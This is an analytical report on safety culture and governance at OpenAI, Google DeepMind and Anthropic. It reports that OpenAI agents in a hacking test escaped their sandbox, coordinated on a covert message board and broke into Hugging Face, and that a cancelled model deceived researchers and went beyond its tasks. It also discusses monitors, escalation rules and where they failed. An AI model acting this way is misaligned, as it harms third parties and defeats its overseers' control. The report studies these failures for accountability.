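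The loss of independence is easier to establish than the spread of responsibility. The new reporting lines are known, but responsibility has spread only if researchers now work differently, and outsiders cannot see whether they do.

### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its current Preparedness Framework, and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. These reports, known as system cards, describe how the company tested a model and what risks it found. They are among the most visible results of professionalization, but Robinson had concluded that they were not enough.

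Robinson wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. He argued that this approach will fail from time to time, and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more powerful. He wanted safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. 华尔街见闻 reports that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe, preventing a reactor meltdown or protecting the financial system from collapse. People were so busy rushing to the next launch that they seldom had a chance to consider major changes.

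Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, and said they "try to make good choices", in a passage quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He did not describe careless newcomers driving out a careful older generation. Much of his complaint is about expertise that OpenAI never acquired. It also suggests a possibility that neither side of the dispute emphasises: a company's habits could stay much the same as it grows but become less safe because its product is more dangerous. Trial and error was a tolerable way to develop an early chatbot, and Robinson thinks OpenAI kept using it for too long.

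Trial and error is attractive when mistakes can be reversed, as in the sycophancy episode, when staff found the fault within days and restored the old model. That would not have been enough if the model had already helped someone make a weapon. OpenAI accepts this in its own framework, which tracks harms that are immediate or irreversible and requires safeguards before release. On paper, the company already rejects trial and error for the worst risks. If Robinson, who helped write the rules, is right that daily work still depends on it, this is a case of decoupling between policy and practice.

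OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". If it does, its safety process can sometimes slow development, but the statement as Reuters reported it gives no examples. Robinson's account also has limits. He led work on transparency, so he knew the safety reports well but may have seen less of how research teams made decisions. Some readers online asked that people who resign from AI companies for reasons of conscience disclose how much stock they hold. That would be useful to know, though owning a lot of stock would not make their criticism wrong.

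His resignation was separate from three dismissals that The Wall Street Journal had reported the day before. OpenAI said it had parted with the three employees for breaking its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. The Journal described them as alignment and safety researchers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Achiam, who had left by then, said that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that the kind of information involved mattered a great deal. If the employees had leaked product plans, the dismissals would have little bearing on safety culture, but if they had tried to pass on a warning, the dismissals could discourage others from doing so. Without knowing which they did, we cannot fairly count the dismissals as evidence for either side.

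### What can departures measure?

People have left OpenAI for different reasons. Rosie Campbell, another safety researcher, cited a change in culture after important colleagues left as a reason for her own departure, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. Her case fits the idea that norms weaken faster when the people who care most about them leave first, because each departure gives the others another reason to leave.

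Fortune (2025) presented Steven Adler's resignation as mainly about an industry-wide race. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig left in February 2026 because OpenAI was introducing advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers, but she expected commercial incentives to weaken those promises. She disagreed with the company's strategy, but her prediction is very close to the argument that growth dilutes safety norms. An employee may reasonably see a change of strategy as proof that the culture has changed, so the two explanations cannot always be separated.

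Counts of public resignations can overstate or understate discontent among staff. At a company of 3,000 people, ordinary turnover of 10% a year would mean 300 departures, so a few angry essays don't establish what most employees think. But from at least 2019 until a former employee exposed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI required people who left to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned, which Obsolete notes were often most of their pay. Those agreements may partly explain the apparent calm before 2024, and criticism may have risen afterwards partly because people felt freer to speak.

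An anonymous survey would be better evidence, because it would include the people who stayed. OpenAI could ask everyone who tests its models questions like those in Boeing's survey, and also ask whether they have ever recommended a delay and what happened afterwards.

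## Why were OpenAI's early warnings in 2026 not passed up?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The models, working as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week to realise its own models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

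OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since late May. The company described these signs on 26 August 2026 in a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, and in a longer technical report.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI does not explain whether the team told anyone |
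| 27 June | A security alert led on-call staff to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board and probing the network | They advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, security staff found that a shared internal service had an administrator-level compromise | They closed the gaps they knew of, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert pointed to unusual activity on internal accounts | They began stopping the test about five and a half hours later and opened a full investigation |

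The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after the on-call staff let the test continue and days after the restart. OpenAI says the leaders handling the incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. It concedes in the blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report uses "could" instead of "should", a weaker admission.

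### Divided knowledge, deadlines and missing rules

Divided knowledge best explains what happened on 5 July. This resembles Vaughan's structural secrecy, except that information seems not to have passed between teams, as well as not moving up. OpenAI acknowledges that this kind of behaviour does not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents. Security staff treated the problem as a break-in and handled it well by that standard, revoking credentials, blocking the known route and telling the software's maker about the flaw within about a day. A researcher who studies how models behave might also have asked why agents on separate tasks were cooperating, and whether they would try again.

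This explanation fits 27 June less well, because the on-call staff had already linked the message board to the test. They may have expected a hacking test to set off security alerts, but OpenAI has not given their reasons. What they learned apparently did not reach the leaders who took charge eight days later, although both groups were responding to security alerts. Some information may therefore have been lost within one part of the company.

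There is also evidence of production pressure. On 29 September The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed executives months before the incident because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the opening of the article, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026) summarises more of it.

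These employees did pass their warning up, and it concerned the weakness that later mattered. Like Ed Pierson at Boeing, they reached people with authority but did not get the change they wanted. Reporters saw the emails, so this evidence is better than recollections. But nobody has shown that a deadline influenced the on-call staff on 27 June. The model behind most of the intrusion was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so its tests had no launch date of their own.

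凤凰网 also quotes Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the AI security company Abundant Security, as saying that OpenAI's security was what one would expect from a research lab that had grown remarkably fast in four years and cared more about beating rivals than protecting its own infrastructure. Saxe sells security, so he has an interest in saying this. Independent researchers told the newspaper that OpenAI at first dismissed their reports of flaws that exposed staff messages and users' chats.

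OpenAI's remedy suggests that the warnings were not passed up because rules were missing. The company already had an incident response plan for AI safety, but afterwards it decided to define which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a test. Without those definitions, on-call staff had to rely on their own judgement. This diagnosis is convenient for OpenAI, though, because managers can write a new rule more easily than they can explain why they turned down a request for better monitoring.

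OpenAI had monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated it on internal coding agents and the training runs it considered riskiest. The software did not run on these hacking tests. OpenAI believes that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but that estimate may be generous because OpenAI improved the software using lessons from the incident. A different monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the people who investigated it let the test continue.

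Each of the three explanations seems to apply to a different moment. Pressure to release on time probably helps explain why the tests lacked monitoring, a lack of rules explains why on-call staff could let a test continue, and divided knowledge explains why leaders restarted the tests so soon.

### The new escalation rules

OpenAI announced its new alert procedure on 18 August, a month after it discovered the intrusion. Eight days later it described the wider plan, some of which was still under development.

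The plan sorts model behaviour by severity and sets a response for each level. Behaviours that can trigger escalation include agents getting around restrictions and communicating without permission. The plan specifies which teams must take part, so that security staff no longer handle these incidents alone. It also sets out who may pause or end a test, isolate systems, notify affected companies and approve a restart. OpenAI has not named the posts that hold these powers, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone who holds them also has a release date to meet.

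For the most severe alerts, the monitoring system pages safety, security and research staff at any hour. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

Under the new rule, on-call staff on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test run, rather than a reason to stop it. They could hardly have called the alert a false alarm, because they had confirmed that the activity was real. However, the rule covers only the most severe alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the system had given the June alert a lower grade, staff could still have let the test run.

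The procedure also relies on employees to report what they see, which makes the dispute over the three dismissals reported in October more important. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the dismissed safety staff had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang allege that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this. If colleagues believe the three, some may not report concerns even when the escalation rules require it.

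### The training pause and the models OpenAI held back

After the incident, OpenAI stopped the research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never before paused part of its development over safety concerns.

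OpenAI wrote that the work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The new monitoring will continue to use about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks.

OpenAI paused partly because of the incident and partly because it had early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model that played no part in the intrusion, might be dangerously good at hacking. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the slowdown on 7 August and noted that the timing of Astra's release had been unclear. OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra in September, so the delay lasted weeks at most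 after that report, though outsiders can't compare the launch date with the original schedule.

OpenAI then cancelled the planned October launch of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. The cancellation is stronger evidence than the pause was that OpenAI's safety process can affect its decisions, since the company gave up a product it was about to sell because of how the model behaved. But the whole industry was under pressure to slow down at the time (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026), and OpenAI might be less cautious once that pressure eases.

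### Did the models cross the Critical threshold?

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI has promised to halt development at that level.

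Several critics thought the models in the incident had met this standard. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the internal model looked "awfully like" a Critical one (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...*). Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, agreed on "a plain reading" of the framework. But he accepted that the phrase about flaws of every severity left room for argument, since it was unclear whether the intrusion had involved the most serious ones. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold.

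OpenAI never declared either model in the incident Critical. It had been treating one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, the level below. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached Critical and called it the first model to receive that designation.

OpenAI's description of the incident partly supports the critics. In its technical report, the company concludes that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to the wording of the second condition. OpenAI could reply that hundreds of agents had pooled their work, whereas the framework measures what a model can do. That would be a weak defence if the company often runs hundreds of copies of a model at once.

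With Astra, OpenAI followed the framework more closely, though it did not stop all development. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and it restarted the large run for later versions of Astra four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. This may still be consistent with its promise, which was to pause only until it had specified the safeguards. The effect of such a promise depends heavily on when the company decides that a model has crossed the threshold.

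Johnson also questioned whether OpenAI had followed a High-level rule requiring protection against a model's own misbehaviour during heavy internal use. When the Midas Project raised the same issue in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI replied that the rule applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The models in the July incident reportedly worked independently for days. If Johnson is right, OpenAI had a relevant rule before the incident and did not apply it, so a lack of rules cannot be the whole explanation.

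### Who should investigate?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, responded to the incident by calling on AI companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them closely. In May it had published a report on 44 cases at several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

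METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed and whether they tried to deceive people. Investigators would then trace the behaviour to its origins in training and judge whether the company's planned fixes would work. To do this, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

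OpenAI gave outsiders part of this access. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, worked at its offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spoke to staff and received about 1,300 transcripts. But *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Staff had already made the decisions of late May, 27 June and 5 July by then, so the outsiders could study why the agents misbehaved but not why people had let them continue.

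The public has only OpenAI's account and what employees have told reporters. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff responded. Its account may also omit an earlier warning. Fortune (2026) describes researchers who found that OpenAI's agents had also been exchanging messages on a German wiki. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and the researchers inferred that employees had found out and intervened without disclosing it. The timing is suggestive but does not establish who at OpenAI knew.

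State investigators may learn more. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Messages written on 27 June would be better evidence of the on-call staff's reasons than what the staff remember now.

### Could written rules have stopped it in time?

Written rules could have helped at each of the three missed opportunities. A rule requiring staff to report unauthorised communication between agents would have given the team in May someone to tell. A rule to stop when in doubt might have ended the test on 27 June. If a restart had needed approval from people who study model behaviour, somebody might have connected the message board with the break-in before 7 July. This is a good argument for professionalization, because capable people with relevant facts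 relied on their own judgement and still missed these opportunities.

But OpenAI wrote these rules after it knew what had gone wrong, just as the US Navy created SUBSAFE after losing *Thresher*. Writing a rule for a failure nobody has seen is much harder. OpenAI also had some formal process in June and July, including automatic alerts, on-call staff and a procedure for security incidents. It used all of these, and its staff still missed the larger danger.

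The case for dilution depends partly on a guess about how a smaller OpenAI would have acted. Had the company still had 150 people, whoever saw the agents' messages in May might well have mentioned them to whoever was deciding about the tests in July. But a company that small might not have had security staff on call to notice anything in June. The emails to executives show that at least two employees still felt able to raise concerns. In their case, the failure was in the response from the people above them, and nobody has shown whether OpenAI's leaders would have responded differently when the company was small.

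OpenAI could let outsiders judge the new rules by publishing how many severe alerts its staff receive, how many lead to a pause and how many they dismiss as false alarms. A high rate of dismissals could mean that the software is too sensitive, or that staff have got used to the alarms, as NASA's engineers got used to damaged O-rings.

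## What became of Google DeepMind's safety review bodies?

DeepMind became part of a large company in 2014, when Google bought what was then a small London lab. Its founders tried to protect their norms through the terms of the sale, and Google promised an ethics board to oversee the lab's technology. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder and the chief executive at the time of the sale, has said the agreement also ruled out military and intelligence uses. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from the lab in June 2026, recounts this in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

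Neither Google nor DeepMind published who sat on the ethics board or what it decided, so outsiders cannot tell whether it ever constrained anyone. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure because they thought a single corporation should not control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted to make safety "trustless", meaning that it would not depend on anyone's good intentions. He later focused on building trust with Google's leaders, so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety issue came up. In effect, he gave up on binding formal process and relied on informal norms at the top of a very large company.

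### Councils that make recommendations

DeepMind built its own review bodies. Digital Journal's *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* reported the launch of the company's ethics and society unit, which studied the effects of AI but did not approve projects. An internal Institutional Review Committee was responsible for approving projects and examined research before publication or release.

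The committee's best-known case is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists wanted the predictions, but they might conceivably help someone design a harmful protein. DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts before deciding how to release the predictions. Careful review was easier in this case because the lab was giving them away and had no customers waiting.

The Responsibility and Safety Council now does this work. It appears to be the same body under a newer name, because Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) says it had met regularly for more than five years. Before the council's review, a Responsible Development and Innovation team considers whether a proposed model, or an update to an existing one, could cause harm. If so, that team and the developers write an Ethics and Safety Assessment, which they revise as the work proceeds.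 The council reads the assessment alongside test results and recommends whether to continue and on what conditions. Because the process covers updates, it could in principle have caught one like OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

According to Google DeepMind (2025), a separate AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, studies the risks of artificial general intelligence and recommends safety measures. Google also had reviewers outside the lab.

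| Body | Who sits on it | What it examines | Known power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board promised in 2014 | Never made public | DeepMind's technology | Unknown |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Senior Google DeepMind leaders, in rotation | Assessments and test results for the lab's models | Recommends whether to proceed, and on what conditions |
| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg | Risks from more general AI | Recommends safety measures |
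| Responsible AI Council | Senior Google executives | New and high-risk issues across Google | Not clear from public descriptions |
| Responsible Innovation team | Specialists in a central Google office | Products, judged against Google's AI Principles | Rated risks and advised teams on fixes |

Senior leaders can get things done, so their recommendations probably influence decisions. But they also run the teams whose models they review, and outsiders do not know who prevails when the council and a product team disagree. The council has no known veto like the one in SUBSAFE.

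The council can apparently change products. Google DeepMind cites SynthID, a tool that watermarks AI-generated images, as a safeguard the council helped bring about. A published example of the council refusing a release would be stronger evidence of its power.

### The merger and the break-up of Google's review team

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other leading AI research group. In a message that Google DeepMind published, Hassabis told staff that the merger would speed up progress and help them build more capable systems safely. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already stopped counting DeepMind among its long-term bets. Fortune (2023) reported that Alphabet moved the lab into corporate costs because other parts of the business were using its technology.

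Google's Responsible Innovation team checked products against the AI Principles, an ethics charter the company published in 2018. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* describes a process in which product teams could request a review before launch. Reviewers then rated the risk by how badly people might suffer if a safeguard was missing or failed. By 2023 Google was reviewing every generative AI project, and the number of reviews had more than doubled in a year to over 500, according to Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023). The change from reviews on request to reviews of every generative AI project is a fairly pure example of professionalization.

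Google did not publish how many reviewers handled the extra work or how often they said no. The counts are also hard to compare, because the earlier description's thousands of reviews since 2019 do not fit easily with a total of about 250 or fewer in 2022. Google may have counted different things.

In January 2024 WIRED reported that Google had broken up its responsible AI innovation team. The team's founder, Jen Gennai, left, and 90% of the staff moved to the trust and safety team, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Some employees doubted that Google would still develop AI responsibly. Google moved people who did this kind of work at least one other time.

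| Date | Who moved | Where they went |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation team | Google's Office of Compliance and Integrity |
| By January 2024 | Most of the same team | Trust and safety, within global affairs |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams in Google Research | Google DeepMind |
| September 2026 | About 90 AI responsibility staff at Google DeepMind | Global affairs |

Google gave a reason for each of the earlier moves. In 2022 it wanted "more centralized governance", according to its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). In 2024 it wanted the research teams "closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to its *Building for our AI future*, where it also promised clearer accountability and more investment in testing. Both reasons are sensible, but they favor opposite arrangements. A central office can apply one standard to the whole company, while specialists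 who work beside the developers can spot problems earlier. Frequent moves also disrupt reviews, because reviewers have to rebuild the contacts through which they hear about problems.

In October 2024 Google also moved the team behind the Gemini app, its rival to ChatGPT, into Google DeepMind. The lab's leaders now had to satisfy consumers as well as oversee research and safety reviews. This gave reviewers a better chance of influencing a popular product, but the organisation that reviewed the product now had to meet its deadlines too.

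### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. About three weeks later, it published a model card, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests. Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

In July 2023, Google and other companies told the US government that they would publish reports on significant new models. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, they also promised to be open about how they assessed severe risks and whether outsiders took part. In August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers.

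Much of the dispute was about what counts as a release. Google had labelled the March version "experimental" and said it would publish a card once the model was generally available. That did not happen until June, so by Google's definition the card was early. The lawmakers wanted Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public could use it, which makes more sense for safety because an experimental model can do as much harm as a finished one with the same abilities. Nobody has shown that Google chose its label to avoid scrutiny, as Boeing's employees did with MCAS, but letting a company choose the label lets it decide when its obligations start.

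Google (2026) describes expert reviews before any model or product launches, and staff may well have completed these for Gemini 2.5 Pro even though the report on its tests came out late. Because of the delay, outsiders could not check the work while the model was spreading. The delay also suggests that Google did not require publication before launch, and a step that isn't required for launch is easy to postpone when a team is busy.

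Google did better in November 2025, when it published the model card for Gemini 3 Pro at launch. Publishing one card on time could be a response to the criticism or just the result of a less hurried schedule. Readers can compare later models, up to and including Gemini 4, by the number of days between the public's first access and the safety report, and by whether the report names outside testers and describes what they found.

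The pressure on the lab has grown since then. In August 2026, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule while OpenAI and Anthropic had released powerful new models. Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) described a lab in trouble. The delay is poor evidence of caution unless someone can show that a safety review caused it.

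### A stronger framework and a weaker pledge

In its 2023 statement to the UK government, Google DeepMind described an idea for controlling future models. Before training, staff would put each model into a risk category by comparing its expected performance with that of earlier models and adding a margin for error. They would then monitor the model during training in case it exceeded the forecast. Anyone who wanted to relax the safeguards for that category would have to justify this to an expert committee.

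The Frontier Safety Framework, which the lab published in May 2024, relies more on early-warning tests. Staff check whether a model is approaching a "critical capability level", at which it could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. If it is, they prepare stronger safeguards. The main danger is that a test may miss an ability the model has.

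| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Critical capability levels and early-warning tests |
| February 2025 | Recommended security levels, a procedure for approving safeguards, and attention to models that deceive their developers |
| September 2025 | Harmful manipulation, models that might resist human control, and reviews of some large internal uses |

The February 2025 revision gave reviewers more formal authority. Absolute Geeks' *Google DeepMind releases 2024 responsible AI report, updates safety framework and principles* lists a new procedure for deployment safeguards among the changes. Developers must make a safety case for a model that has reached a critical level, and an internal governance body must find the case adequate before the model becomes generally available. This formally lets the body block a release, but its members still work for Google, and "general availability"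 is the same phrase that left room for an experimental launch. The framework's third version added manipulation a few months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework, so the two labs disagreed about which risks were worth tracking.

Google also revised its AI Principles on 4 February 2025, removing its bans on weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and on surveillance that violated international norms. Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner finds that statement impossible to reconcile with the removal of the bans.

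Google had always been able to change its old pledge without anyone else's consent, and it introduced the list of forbidden uses with a warning that "this list may evolve". Adding deception to the framework looks like what Barkett and colleagues call learning, because researchers had come to take that risk more seriously. Google justified the change to its principles by citing the spread of AI and the need for democracies to lead in developing it. This argument was strategic and did not rely on any finding that AI weapons had become safer.

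### Turner's case for binding structures

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to make their models available for "all lawful use". Turner wanted Google to refuse unless the contract ruled out lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, including a review body. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, posted as turntrout, he says he suggested that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, head the review body. More than 250 Google DeepMind employees signed his petition asking Dean to fight for limits.

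Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. Junior staff gave it a first review, but the senior staff never replied. According to a longer version of *Why I left Google DeepMind*, senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign such a deal. Google signed one in April. Turner learned of it from a group chat and says the company never announced it internally. The contract allows any lawful government use, according to the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026).

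Turner had been trying to get principled people to use their influence. Dean and Hassabis had both pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Dean had publicly backed Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over the same demand. Turner believed Dean could have stopped Google's deal by threatening to leave. He concluded that society cannot rely on ethically motivated people to stand firm, and that it needs "binding contracts, independent auditors, and review bodies that cannot be quietly dissolved", and eventually laws.

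Turner's evidence about what Dean and Hassabis did is partly inference. He guesses from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to resign, but Dean may have made the threat and Google called his bluff. Turner accepts that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse, though he thinks Google's terms were close to the worst he had imagined possible. Both claims are hard to check because the contract is classified. Some people think democracies should have unrestricted access to the best AI, and they would not regard the deal as a failure of conscience.

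The failure to answer Turner's proposal is easier to judge. He escalated a concern to the chief executive with a detailed remedy, and the people assigned to consider it let the matter lapse until Google had signed. A company with a working process could have rejected the proposal and told him why. The petition also counts against the simplest version of the dilution argument. Hundreds of employees still held the old norm twelve years after the sale, but they had no formal power over the decision.

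Turner's remedy needs more than written rules, because Google already had public principles and employed reviewers to apply them. The 2014 promise was apparently part of a contract, but it is unclear who could have enforced it once Google owned DeepMind. "Binding" in Turner's remedy therefore has to mean that someone outside the company's management can refuse consent or go to court.

### More reach or less independence?

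Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He became the lab's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the lab. In Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis writes that he will keep working with Google's chief executive on AGI strategy and will advise the lab's new leaders. He can still influence strategy, but he no longer runs the organisation that builds the models. Any protection his personal standing gave the safety reviewers now depends more on his successor.

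Weeks later Google moved about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility out of the lab and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports internal concern that the team would lose independence and find it harder to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports fears that staff would lose access. These are predictions, which Google could disprove by letting the team keep testing models before release.

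The move may affect independence less than it seems to. Tom Lue, a Google DeepMind vice-president, already oversaw the lab's legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams, according to Stanford's *Tom Lue*, so safety staff shared a boss with the people who dealt with governments even before the reorganisation. A policy executive might want a reassuring account of a model when a law is under debate, just as a product executive might want one before a launch. The greater distance from developers is probably a more serious problem, because reviewers who hear about a model late have less chance to change it.

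Being absorbed into Google seems to have given reviewers more reach. They gained a say over products with hundreds of millions of users, and Google could pay for more tests and specialists than a small lab could. The structural evidence that they lost independence is strong. The founders failed to win legal autonomy, managers sit on the councils, and Google has repeatedly reorganised its reviewers without needing anyone's permission. But nobody outside the company knows how independent the original ethics board was in practice, so there is no reliable baseline for measuring a decline.

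Outsiders also cannot tell how the councils behave now. Google DeepMind (2025) says the Responsibility and Safety Council monitors emerging risks and reviews assessments, which would be true of a demanding council or a compliant one. Google could publish how many projects the council has delayed, changed or refused each year without revealing technical secrets. It could also disclose whether the council ever considered the Pentagon contract.

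## Has Anthropic's written safety policy held as it grew?

Seven people left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. Former employees told Nolan that the founders left mainly because OpenAI's leaders did not seem to take safety seriously enough, though some also mentioned personal conflict between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who became Anthropic's chief executive. The company had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early recruits came from the AI safety community. Many belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks.

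By November 2026 Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees. It listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November and ended the day worth about $1.76 trillion. Revenue grew faster than staff. Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's prospectus, gives revenue of $41 million for 2023, $4.6 billion for 2025 and $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in the year to September 2026. Unless safety staff grew much faster than the rest of the company, each safety employee now has far more business to keep up with.

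Anthropic wrote its safety norms down early, in the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023, when it was still a small business. This makes it a demanding test of both the dilution and professionalization views. If norms weaken even in a company whose founders left another lab over safety, the effect of growth is probably hard to resist. Professionalization also had an unusually good start there, because the people who wrote the rules believed in them.

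### How the Responsible Scaling Policy works

Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), lists capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make a model dangerous, and sets safeguards for each. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds.

| Threshold | What the AI could do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help someone with basic technical training to make and use one | Screen conversations, vet exempt users, pay people to find weaknesses, guard against theft |
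| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on how staff monitor them |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, and attempt much stronger security |

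Every three to six months, staff assess these dangers in a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The officer also reviews major contracts, oversees resources for safety work and interprets the policy. Both the chief executive and the current officer, Sam McCandlish, are co-founders. Under SUBSAFE, by contrast, someone with no responsibility for cost or schedule has to agree.

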